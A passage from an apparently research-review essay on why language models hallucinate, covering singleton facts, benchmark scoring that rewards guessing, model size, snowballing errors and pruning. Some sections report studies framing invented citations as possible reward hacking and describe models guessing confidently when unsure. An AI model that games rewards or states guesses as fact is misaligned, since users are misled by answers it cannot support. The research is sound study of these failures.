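Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted link in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. The models learned from 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then generated new ones. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

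Leaving aside the small terms, a rate of 50% with only singletons satisfies the bound if miscalibration is at least 50%, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton share. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship more than any particular rate. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and data.

Much of this result could also come from a weakness of bigram models. If two films share a director, the model can begin with one film's cast and finish with the other's genre and year. A text with more singletons contains more distinct films, which gives the model more chances to mix them up. Consistent with this, Miao and Kearns found that models that use more of the preceding items hallucinated less.

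They also fine-tuned four transformers from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with singleton shares from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower shares again led to less hallucination. They then deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating some examples. In T5-small, with a singleton share of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

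The drop in T5-small fits the theory, which predicts a lower minimum hallucination rate for a less calibrated model. But Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote freely, so it could improve simply by writing about familiar people more often. When they asked for a particular person's details, accuracy stayed about the same with this method but kept improving slowly under ordinary training. Someone asking about an obscure person would therefore gain little from the method. The study is also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala in the acknowledgements, and the two listed reviewers have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala.

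### Why guessing survives post-training

The bounds apply to base models, and developers do not have to keep a model calibrated after pretraining. OpenAI says hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and abstain on all others. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper with OpenAI researchers, said in a talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. OpenAI also rejects the idea that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinating.

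To explain why post-training falls short, OpenAI compares models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a student who is right with probability p can expect p points from answering and none from leaving a blank, so even a wild guess is worth making. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that picked dates at random would get about 10 right on average. It would rank above a model that abstained every time, despite giving about 3,640 false answers.

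OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. OpenAI argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not change much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

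Access to a search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing useful. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounted letters.

The calculation about scores is indisputable, but how much scores affect models depends on what developers do. Developers can train for more than accuracy, and some clearly have. In the SimpleQA comparison, OpenAI's newer model abstained far more often than the older one and was slightly less accurate. Such cases support OpenAI's claim that hallucination is avoidable, but they also suggest that accuracy leaderboards constrain developers less than the argument implies.

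### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI's remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions, an approach often called an open rubric. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p can then expect the following score from answering:

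p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, which is the rule the AA-Omniscience index uses. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3, although OpenAI's paper gives it as 2.

Suppose a calibrated model is 95% confident in each of its answers to 40 questions, 80% in 30 others and 40% in the remaining 30. The table shows its expected results if it follows the rule, and its expected score if it always answers.

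| Target | Penalty | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score | Score if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 54 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 38 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 | −160 |

The model can get the best score in every row only if it is given the target. If it always answered the same 70 questions, it would score 62 instead of 74 at a target of 0, and −10 instead of 20 at a target of 0.9. A test with an undisclosed penalty therefore favours whichever model happens to be cautious enough for that penalty. With an open rubric, one model can score best at every target by adjusting when it answers, which OpenAI calls behavioural calibration. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across several targets, without asking the model to state its confidence.

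OpenAI wants established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt such targets, and accepts that the chosen values may be somewhat arbitrary. Stating the rubric openly can also encourage guessing. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, which amounts to a target of 0. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model knows, but it shows little about when the model would abstain.

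The experiment for the *Nature* version varies the instructions in a similar way. Its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models under different instructions about abstaining. This design can show how far existing models adjust to instructions, but not whether the scoring of past benchmarks taught them to guess, because their training stays the same. Models that behave well under a stated target may also behave differently for ordinary users, who rarely state one.

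### Objections to the theory

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, as OpenAI acknowledges, citing India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers had also studied such penalties, and one team had already stated them in prompts. OpenAI mainly adds the proposal to put explicit targets into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. The recommendation is therefore less original than the theorem, but this does not weaken the case for it.

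A more substantial objection is that the bounds apply to base models, while most people use models that have had post-training. The 2025 version, unlike the 2023 version, allows a base model to abstain, but a calibrated base model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text. People seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so the text contains few examples to imitate. The bounds can therefore explain where guesses come from, but explaining why guessing persists in a finished chatbot depends on the less certain argument about grading.

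The theory also does little to explain errors on facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala discuss invented references to articles and books, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Most publications appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. They make a similar point about faithfulness errors, which a model could in principle avoid by checking its answer against the document it was given.

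Ruscio and Thompson found that some models also get a question right in one format and wrong in another, so those errors cannot be caused by a fact missing from the training text. OpenAI would class them as failures of a poor model, but that doesn't really explain why they happen.

Penalties for guessing can prevent an error only if the model has low confidence in its answer. Confidence is low in the birthday example because a calibrated model spreads its probability over 365 dates, and DeepSeek-V3's three different answers fit that pattern. Penalties would not prevent the errors that Guo and Li's theorem predicts, because the model is as confident in those errors as in the facts. Asking a model the same question many times can roughly distinguish the two kinds of error, since a guess should vary and a false memory should stay the same.

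In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) objects that OpenAI names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. To try to separate them, Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. A third of the questions called for well-indexed sources, a third called for real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct source. A model is unlikely to know a correct citation for questions in either of the last two groups, but an honest answer would differ between them.

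The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models across the 12 versions first tested, and by 41.5 points more across 15. Asking for a longer answer did not explain the whole effect. These results fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that the increase would be largest where the pressure to invent a source was strongest, and it was not.

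Naboulsi also acknowledges a simpler possible explanation for the rise from 4.8%. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that ignores a request for sources has few opportunities to invent one. The measured rates may also be too high, because the judge model checked citations with web searches that became less reliable during the study, so it sometimes failed to confirm real works. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may be the cause, but that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

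## Do larger models confabulate less?

The three explanations predict different effects of size. If surplus parameters preserve loose associations, a larger network trained on the same text should make more false statements, or at least more of those in which a common fact displaces a rare one. If models have too little room for rare facts, a larger network should make fewer false statements, and a network of the same size trained on more facts should make more. In OpenAI's account, adding parameters cannot supply a fact that follows no pattern and is missing from the training text, and whether the model then guesses depends on its post-training. A larger model should therefore answer more questions correctly, but it need not guess less often on the rest.

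Many tests of size give the model no option to abstain, so they provide better evidence about knowledge than about guessing.

### An early result in the opposite direction

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found in *TruthfulQA* (2021) that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. They asked 817 questions about matters that some people get wrong, such as popular myths. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. They had predicted that larger models would do worse, because larger models imitate their training text more closely, and that text repeats common misconceptions.

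This explanation does not involve interference between facts. A model that repeats a widespread myth may have learned exactly what its training text contained, and extra parameters would help it learn that text. The result may not carry over to rare facts, because the training text is much less likely to contain a popular false answer about an obscure botanist's birthplace.

The larger models may have been less truthful partly because they gave more informative answers, whereas an evasive reply avoids falsehood. Evasion cannot fully explain the difference, because larger models were also less truthful in a multiple-choice version, where the model has to pick an answer. In that version, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one, although no model did significantly better than random guessing.

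*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, also points out that Lin, Hilton and Evans had selected the questions adversarially against the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was bound to lower that model's score. But the same trend appeared in the GPT-2, GPT-J and T5 families, so this selection does not fully explain it.

### Models trained on a known set of facts

With most models, nobody outside the developer knows which facts the training text contained. Hron, Culp and colleagues (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024) removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a Google database of facts. Each fact has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They gave each model a subject and a predicate,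 and counted its answer as a hallucination if the database did not list that object for the pair.

On a sample of about 6.5 million facts, larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less. The largest one, after up to 200 passes through the data, was wrong on about 5% of the facts it had trained on. With ten times as many facts, models of the same size did worse after the same number of passes. Both results are what we would expect if models hallucinate because they have limited room to store facts. The rates for two middle-sized models, however, rose in places without a matching rise in training loss.

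The smaller sample also gives a fairly direct test of the claim about surplus parameters. With that sample, the largest model had about 250 parameters per fact, compared with about 25 with the larger sample. At 2 bits per parameter, 250 parameters could hold 500 bits, far more than a typical fact needs, but the largest model still did better than the smaller ones.

Size alone did not make the models reliable. They needed at least 20 passes over the training data to approach their lowest error rates, whereas developers usually train on a text only once or a few times. Reducing errors on the training facts to 5% also took a model about ten times larger than recommended by a standard rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and text. On facts missing from the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time, and very long training eventually made this worse. The models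 could not abstain, so their high error rate on these facts is unsurprising.

Some errors came from how the software picked tokens. Hron and colleagues normally sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities. When they always took the most likely token instead, the largest model's error rate fell from about 5% to 1.5%. But models then listed fewer of the valid answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper.

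Hron and colleagues also report that the errors of larger models were harder to detect. They trained classifiers to spot hallucinations and found that the area under the precision-recall curve was smallest for the largest models. This area depends partly on how often a model errs, although they treat it as independent. A classifier that guesses at random has an area equal to the share of answers that are hallucinations, so the area would tend to shrink as errors became rarer, even if the classifiers were equally good.

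The experiment controlled its training data better than any comparison of released models does. However, the facts were in a rigid format, each one appeared exactly once per pass, and even the largest model was small by current standards. Ordinary text repeats facts and contains regular patterns of language, so adding data often improves a model.

### Scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations* tested released models on facts with very different frequencies. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change (about 1.2 million scholarly works) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). An automated service compared each reference with bibliographic databases. References gained points for a correct title, identifier, author list, year and venue, and lost points for contradictions. The result was then multiplied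 by a rating of the reference's relevance.

For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the researchers fitted this curve:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores this formula predicts.

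| Model size | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

In this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the literature on a topic. The curve explains 60% of the variance in scores across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size accounts for 42 percentage points, and topic frequency adds 18. Much of the remaining variance comes from differences between models of the same size, whose scores differed by as much as 0.23.

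The correct references also fit the view that larger models store rarer facts. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author named Smith in all 24 topics. If surplus parameters caused popular items to crowd out rare ones, this repetition should have been most obvious in the largest models.

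Still, the study is observational. The researchers did not vary how often a fact appeared in training, and they estimated that frequency only roughly, from the number of works in a database. Newer and larger models often differ in training data and methods as well as size. The published standard errors treat all 384 results as independent, although the same models and topics recur, so they understate the uncertainty. One of the researchers co-founded the verification service and has a financial interest in it. To reduce this conflict of interest, his four co-authors checked the service against their own ratings and found no invented references among those it had certified as real.

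The curve is least reliable far outside the range of model sizes tested. *Predictable Confabulations* estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are many times the size of the largest dense model in the fit.

The prompt also asked for ten references and forbade any commentary, so a model that knew only three could not say so without breaking the instructions. The curve therefore shows how accurately models recall references when told to produce them. It does not show whether larger models are better at abstaining.

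### Requests that no program can satisfy

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether programming models notice when they should not answer a request. They gave 270 faulty requests to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an unlimited stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that does not exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if it included code that relied on the false premise, even if the model added a warning.

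Models hallucinated on 54% of these requests and refused 31%. On most of the rest they gave a sound answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that did have a solution, so they were not generally inclined to refuse. The table shows how the hallucination rate changed with model size.

| Type of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
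|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible software that does not exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspellings and other altered tasks | 34% | 10% | 13% |

The packages in the third row are a subset of those in the second and belong to the public libraries for JavaScript and Rust. They matter for security because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for programmers to install it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, invented details for all 22 packages. For one package, it supplied installation commands, configuration options and a security tip.

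A model can learn well-known impossibilities because textbooks state them repeatedly, but no text lists all the packages that do not exist. To reject a false name, a model must have stored the real names precisely enough to distinguish them from it, and Guo and Li's theorem shows that this can take a lot of memory. The larger models' modest improvement is consistent with this explanation.

However, hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request, which suggests that storage is not the only cause. The rate was 21 percentage points higher when a request asked for an example for internal documentation than when it was a casual question or came from a learner. Each request had only one wording, so the requests themselves could explain part of the difference. But the wordings ranked in the same order by hallucination rate after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.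 Whether a model questions a premise therefore seems to depend partly on how the user presents it.

The effect of size is also less certain than the table suggests. Dasu and colleagues ran the models with up to 32 billion parameters at a reduced precision of 4 bits per weight and the larger ones at full precision. Some of the difference between smaller and larger models could come from this compression. For nonexistent software, the correlation with size was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

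The two most closely matched models in the study show almost no benefit from size. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, share a training recipe, and both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% compared with 30%) but not on nonexistent software (80% compared with 79%). The models also differed in numerical precision, which should have favoured the larger one.

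MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest overall confabulation rate, at 23%. It invented details for only 31% of the nonexistent software, but on 28 of the study's 361 prompts, including eight that had solutions, it used up its allowance of 16,384 tokens on reasoning and never answered.

### Errors that build up in long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the idea that larger models are more reliable. Chakrabarti, who also co-wrote the ND-LoRA paper, studied how errors accumulate within an answer. Eleven models from three families wrote long answers to prompts, including 401 from a test called LongFact++. A Claude model with web search then split the answers into claims and checked each one.

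Chakrabarti fitted a curve to measure how the chance that a claim lacks support changes from the beginning of an answer to its end, and defines degradation as the rise in that chance divided by its starting value. The table gives the LongFact++ results for the Qwen3 family. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points | Slope in log-odds |
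|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | ≈72% | ≈9 | 0.40 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | ≈57% | ≈19 | 0.75 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | ≈49% | ≈23 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | ≈42% | ≈20 | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | ≈34% | ≈15 | 0.81 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | ≈28% | ≈17 | 1.14 |

Over the course of an answer, the largest model deteriorates about eleven times as much as the smallest in relative terms, but it is far more accurate throughout. It makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of its answers than the 1.7-billion-parameter model does at the start. The title's claim that reliability falls with size is true only if reliability means how well a model maintains its initial accuracy.

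The relative measure also exaggerates the trend. A model that starts with 63% of its claims unsupported cannot get more than 59% worse, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The slope in log-odds, which has no such ceiling, rises from 0.40 for the smallest model to 1.00 for the 4-billion-parameter one, then shows no clear trend. Deterioration seems to increase with size among the smallest models, but there is little sign of a further increase beyond 4 billion parameters.

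Another of Chakrabarti's tests, on 48 subjects from real chatbot conversations, is less favourable to large models. At the start of answers, 89.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported, compared with 45.0% of the largest model's. By the end, the fitted rates were about 92% and 85%, so the largest model had lost most of its advantage. The margins of error are wide, and the largest model still did better over whole answers, with 37.1% of its claims supported, compared with 16.5% for the smallest.

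Chakrabarti attributes the deterioration to snowballing, in which one false statement makes others more likely. A model continues from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. If a biography names the wrong university for a scientist, for example, the next sentence may name a supervisor who worked there. The second mistake is consistent with the first, and the model may state it confidently.

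Chakrabarti measured this by comparing claims that followed a supported claim with claims that followed an unsupported one, using only answers that contained both kinds. In the smallest model, the chance that the next claim was unsupported was 74% after a supported claim and 80% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chances were 29% and 50%, a ratio of 1.71. The larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in either case, but a previous unsupported claim affected it more. The ratio stayed above 1 when the models always chose the most likely token, so snowballing does not require random sampling.

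Neither result proves that early mistakes cause later ones. Writers often begin with the best-known facts about a subject and move on to obscure details. A large model could get the well-known facts right and the obscure ones wrong, while a small model gets both wrong, so the large model would appear to deteriorate more. Neighbouring claims may also both be false because they concern the same poorly known part of someone's life.

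Chakrabarti therefore tried to interrupt the process. At each step the software compared the model's probability for each possible token, p_M, with the probability from a stronger model of the same family, p_O:

δ = log p_M − log p_O

The average of δ over the tokens the model might choose measures its overall disagreement with the stronger model. The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement differs from token to token. A model cannot calculate this variance from its own probabilities alone, because the calculation also requires p_O.

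When the model gave an unusually low probability to the stronger model's preferred token, the software adjusted the next few choices. It reduced the probability of tokens whose δ was far from the average, without changing the average. With the best settings, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8%.

The stronger model determined both when to intervene and which tokens to make less likely, so some of the improvement may come from its greater knowledge. Chakrabarti kept the average of δ constant to avoid copying the stronger model's answer. In the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, raising the variance did not help, which supports the claim that variance matters. But Chakrabarti chose the best settings for each model after seeing the results, and those four tests used only 20 to 23 answers each. The paper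 therefore presents the reduction as an upper limit, not as a method that developers could use without a stronger model.

A second experiment intervened only between two consecutive false claims and prevented the second one in 21% to 60% of cases. This is weaker evidence of snowballing than it seems, because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the next claim was false, so almost any change to the text in between could have corrected some of them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervention prevented 33% to 39%, whereas generating the next claim again would have produced a supported one about half the time, judging by the model's overall rate of supported claims.

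Snowballing could still explain why a model with good factual recall writes unreliable long answers. It would add errors to those caused by missing knowledge, and short-answer tests would not detect the added errors.

### Size and willingness to guess

Recall of short facts rises steadily with model size. Accuracy on Li's factual questions increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Li did not penalise wrong answers, so this result mainly reflects how much the models know.

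Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. The total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' accuracy, while the number active for each token explained only 41%. This suggests that accuracy depends more on how much a model can store than on how much computation it does for each token. The subnetworks that a given token does not use may still hold facts needed to answer other questions.

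By contrast, size does not reliably predict how often models guess. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for instance, had a higher overall index than some models of similar or larger size. On the AA-Omniscience leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, so it gave at most one wrong answer per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy, gave about 24 per hundred.

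Post-training can also cause accuracy scores to understate a model's knowledge. Li warns that refusals by heavily safety-tuned models can lower accuracy by tens of percentage points on questions the models could otherwise answer.

The number of false answers depends on how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, which makes 42 wrong answers per hundred questions. If a model ten times larger gets 46% right and guesses at the same rate, it gives about 32 wrong answers. If post-training raises the larger model's guessing rate to 80%, it gives about 43, which cancels the benefit of its extra knowledge.

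Two studies compared how often models of different sizes within a family abstain from answering, and their results differ. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 collections of questions, many of which a model should decline to answer. One such question asks how much of a prescribed drug to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, which determines the dose. On average, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on nearly the same share of the unanswerable questions.

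*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), on the other hand, found that within two model families, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, larger models abstained more often when they should. The models answered questions about what was visible in a physical space. A larger model could still do worse than a smaller one from a different family.

Neither result directly measures guessing about rare facts, because a model must reason about the question to notice that a dog's weight is missing and attend to an image to notice that a camera has not shown the sink. Kirichenko and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify replies as abstentions or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. They also found that two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than models of the same size without it. This training changed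 abstention far more than a fiftyfold increase in the number of parameters did.

### Controls that released models lack

Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of parameter count, because models of different sizes may also have trained on different texts or made a different number of passes over the same text. Hron and colleagues found that both the number of facts and the number of passes affect errors. Without access to the training text, a researcher cannot tell whether a larger model gets an obscure fact right because it has more parameters or because it trained on that fact more often.

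The models being compared also need the same post-training. If a developer trains its flagship model, but not a smaller one, to abstain, researchers could mistake the effect of that training for an effect of size. Using models from a matched family, such as the two gpt-oss models, reduces this problem, but the same post-training may still work differently at different sizes. Researchers can at least run all the models at the same numerical precision and give them the same instructions about abstaining.

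Hallucination rates are also hard to compare across models because each model's rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. A small model might miss 80 questions out of 100 and a large one 40, and those 40 are likely to be more obscure. If models abstain more readily on completely unfamiliar subjects, the large model will look more cautious even if both would behave identically on the same question. A fairer comparison would use facts that neither model could know, such as details of invented people, along with real questions that both can answer.

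A better experiment would train models of several sizes from scratch on the same ordinary text, with a known number of mentions of each fact, and repeat each training run to measure chance variation. Researchers would then give every model the same post-training and count its correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At least one model would need far more parameters than its facts require, to test the claim that such a model confabulates more than a smaller one that has also learned all the facts.

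## Does removing weights reduce confabulation?

Released models of different sizes can also differ in training text and post-training. A pruned model shares both with its original, so any difference in their errors comes from the pruning. If loose associations cause confabulation, moderate pruning should reduce falsehoods, but it should worsen recall if the cause is limited room to store facts. OpenAI's account makes no direct prediction about weights, but a model that loses facts and still guesses when unsure would make more errors.

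The results depend on which kind of error researchers measure. Pruned models have written summaries that score as more faithful to the source document, but they recall fewer facts from memory.

### How a pruning method chooses weights

A pruning method scores every weight and sets those with the lowest scores to zero. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, uses the size of the weight:

S_ij = |W_ij|

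Here W_ij is the weight from a layer's input j to its output i. This score ignores how active the input is, even though a small weight on a very active input can affect the output more than a large weight on a barely active one.

Wanda, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes activity into account:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

To get ‖X_j‖, the software runs a small sample of text through the model, records the values of input j, and takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a ‖X_j‖ of 1, while another is 0.1 and its input has a ‖X_j‖ of 10. Wanda scores them 0.5 and 1.0, so it would remove the 0.5 weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would start with the 0.1 weight.

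SparseGPT, published by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh in the same year, also considers whether other weights could take over:

S_ij = W_ij² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]_jj

The matrix XXᵀ measures how strongly each pair of inputs is active together, and λ is a small constant that ensures the matrix has an inverse. If no two inputs overlap and λ is zero, this score is the square of Wanda's. If input j instead has a cosine of 0.9 with one other input, the score falls to 19% of that value, because changing the weight on the other input could make up for most of the effect of removing this one. SparseGPT then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removed, while Wanda leaves them unchanged. Neither method retrains the model.

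Developers also choose a pattern for the removed weights. Unstructured pruning can remove weights in any position, while the 2:4 pattern requires two of every four consecutive weights to be zero. If a block of four has scores of 9, 8, 7 and 1, the 2:4 pattern removes the 7, even if every weight in the next block scores below 3. Developers accept this loss because some graphics processors can skip zeros arranged in this way. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) pruned half the weights of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The 2:4 pattern raised the model's speed from about 41,000 to 71,000 tokens a second, while unstructured pruning raised it only to about 42,000.

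The damage from pruning depends greatly on the method and on the pattern of weights removed. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, removed half the weights of Llama-2 7B in several ways and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. Before pruning, it was 6.49.

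| Method | Unstructured | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 19.07 | 78.29 |
| SparseGPT | 7.94 | 10.79 |
| Wanda | 7.93 | 12.46 |

If a model makes more errors after magnitude pruning, the method may have removed the wrong weights. SparseGPT and Wanda choose which weights to remove more carefully, so they are a fairer test of the claim about surplus parameters.

### More faithful summaries

The main evidence that pruning helps comes from the same study. Chrysostomou and colleagues dropped magnitude pruning and two of their seven models because of poor perplexity. They then used SparseGPT and Wanda to remove half the weights from the other five, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised documents from three datasets of news articles, one of legal terms of service and one of medical trials.

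The team scored each summary with three automatic measures. Two versions of SummaC use an entailment model to compare each summary sentence with the document's sentences, then average the results. The third measure, HaRiM+, compares each word's probability with and without the document, and treats words that do not depend on the document as a sign of confabulation risk.

Five models, five datasets, three measures, two pruning methods and two sparsity patterns gave 300 comparisons. The pruned model had a significantly lower hallucination risk in 284 of them, and the original scored better in only one. Risk also fell steadily as sparsity increased. For Llama-2 13B pruned with Wanda, one SummaC risk ratio fell from 0.98 at 10% sparsity to 0.90 at 30% and 0.73 at 50%, where 1 means no change from the original.

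These ratios compare consistency scores, not numbers of false claims. A ratio of 0.73 means that the original model's score was 73% of the pruned model's, not that the pruned model made 27% fewer errors. The result also applies only to models that tolerate pruning well, because the models that pruning damaged most were left out.

To check the automatic scores, Chrysostomou and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model had written which. Two participants judged every pair and a third settled disagreements. The comparison covered Llama-2 7B, which had gained most from pruning, and Mistral 7B, which had gained least, each pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern.

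| Which summary... | Llama-2 7B, original | Llama-2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| matches the document's meaning better? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

For Llama-2, a split as uneven as 31 to 14 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The difference for Mistral could easily be due to chance. The counts show which summary in each pair was worse, not how many summaries contained a hallucination, so a pair with equally bad summaries would not appear in the first row. The pruned models also omitted more, and participants more often preferred the original models for overall meaning.

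### Copying from the document

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of a model's stored knowledge and so makes it rely more on the document it is summarizing. Stored knowledge could explain one of their examples of a hallucination, in which the article describes the boxer Amir Khan as born in Bolton, an English town, but the summary has Boston. Boston is probably far more common in the training text, so this looks like a strong association displacing a weaker one. If pruning weakened such associations without damaging the model's ability to copy from the document, summaries would improve.

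This result is the most favourable to the view about loose associations, but it could occur without any surplus. Removing accurate and useful knowledge would also make a model rely more on the document, and would do little harm to a summary.

Summaries shared more wording with their sources at high sparsity. The 2:4 pattern removes more of the important weights than unstructured pruning does, and models pruned with it copied more in 114 of 150 comparisons. They also usually had lower hallucination risk. For Mistral, the correlation between risk and shared wording was as strong as −0.97. But this correlation covers only a few levels of sparsity, and two quantities that both change steadily with sparsity will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

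Copying also cannot explain the whole drop in hallucination risk. In the Llama-2 models, the risk was already falling before sparsity reached about 30%, while overlap with the article was still falling too. Overlap rose only after that. The SummaC measures favour copying by design, because a sentence taken word for word from the article nearly always counts as supported. Copied sentences are faithful to the article, but a summary made of them can still miss its main point.

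### Recall fails before reading does

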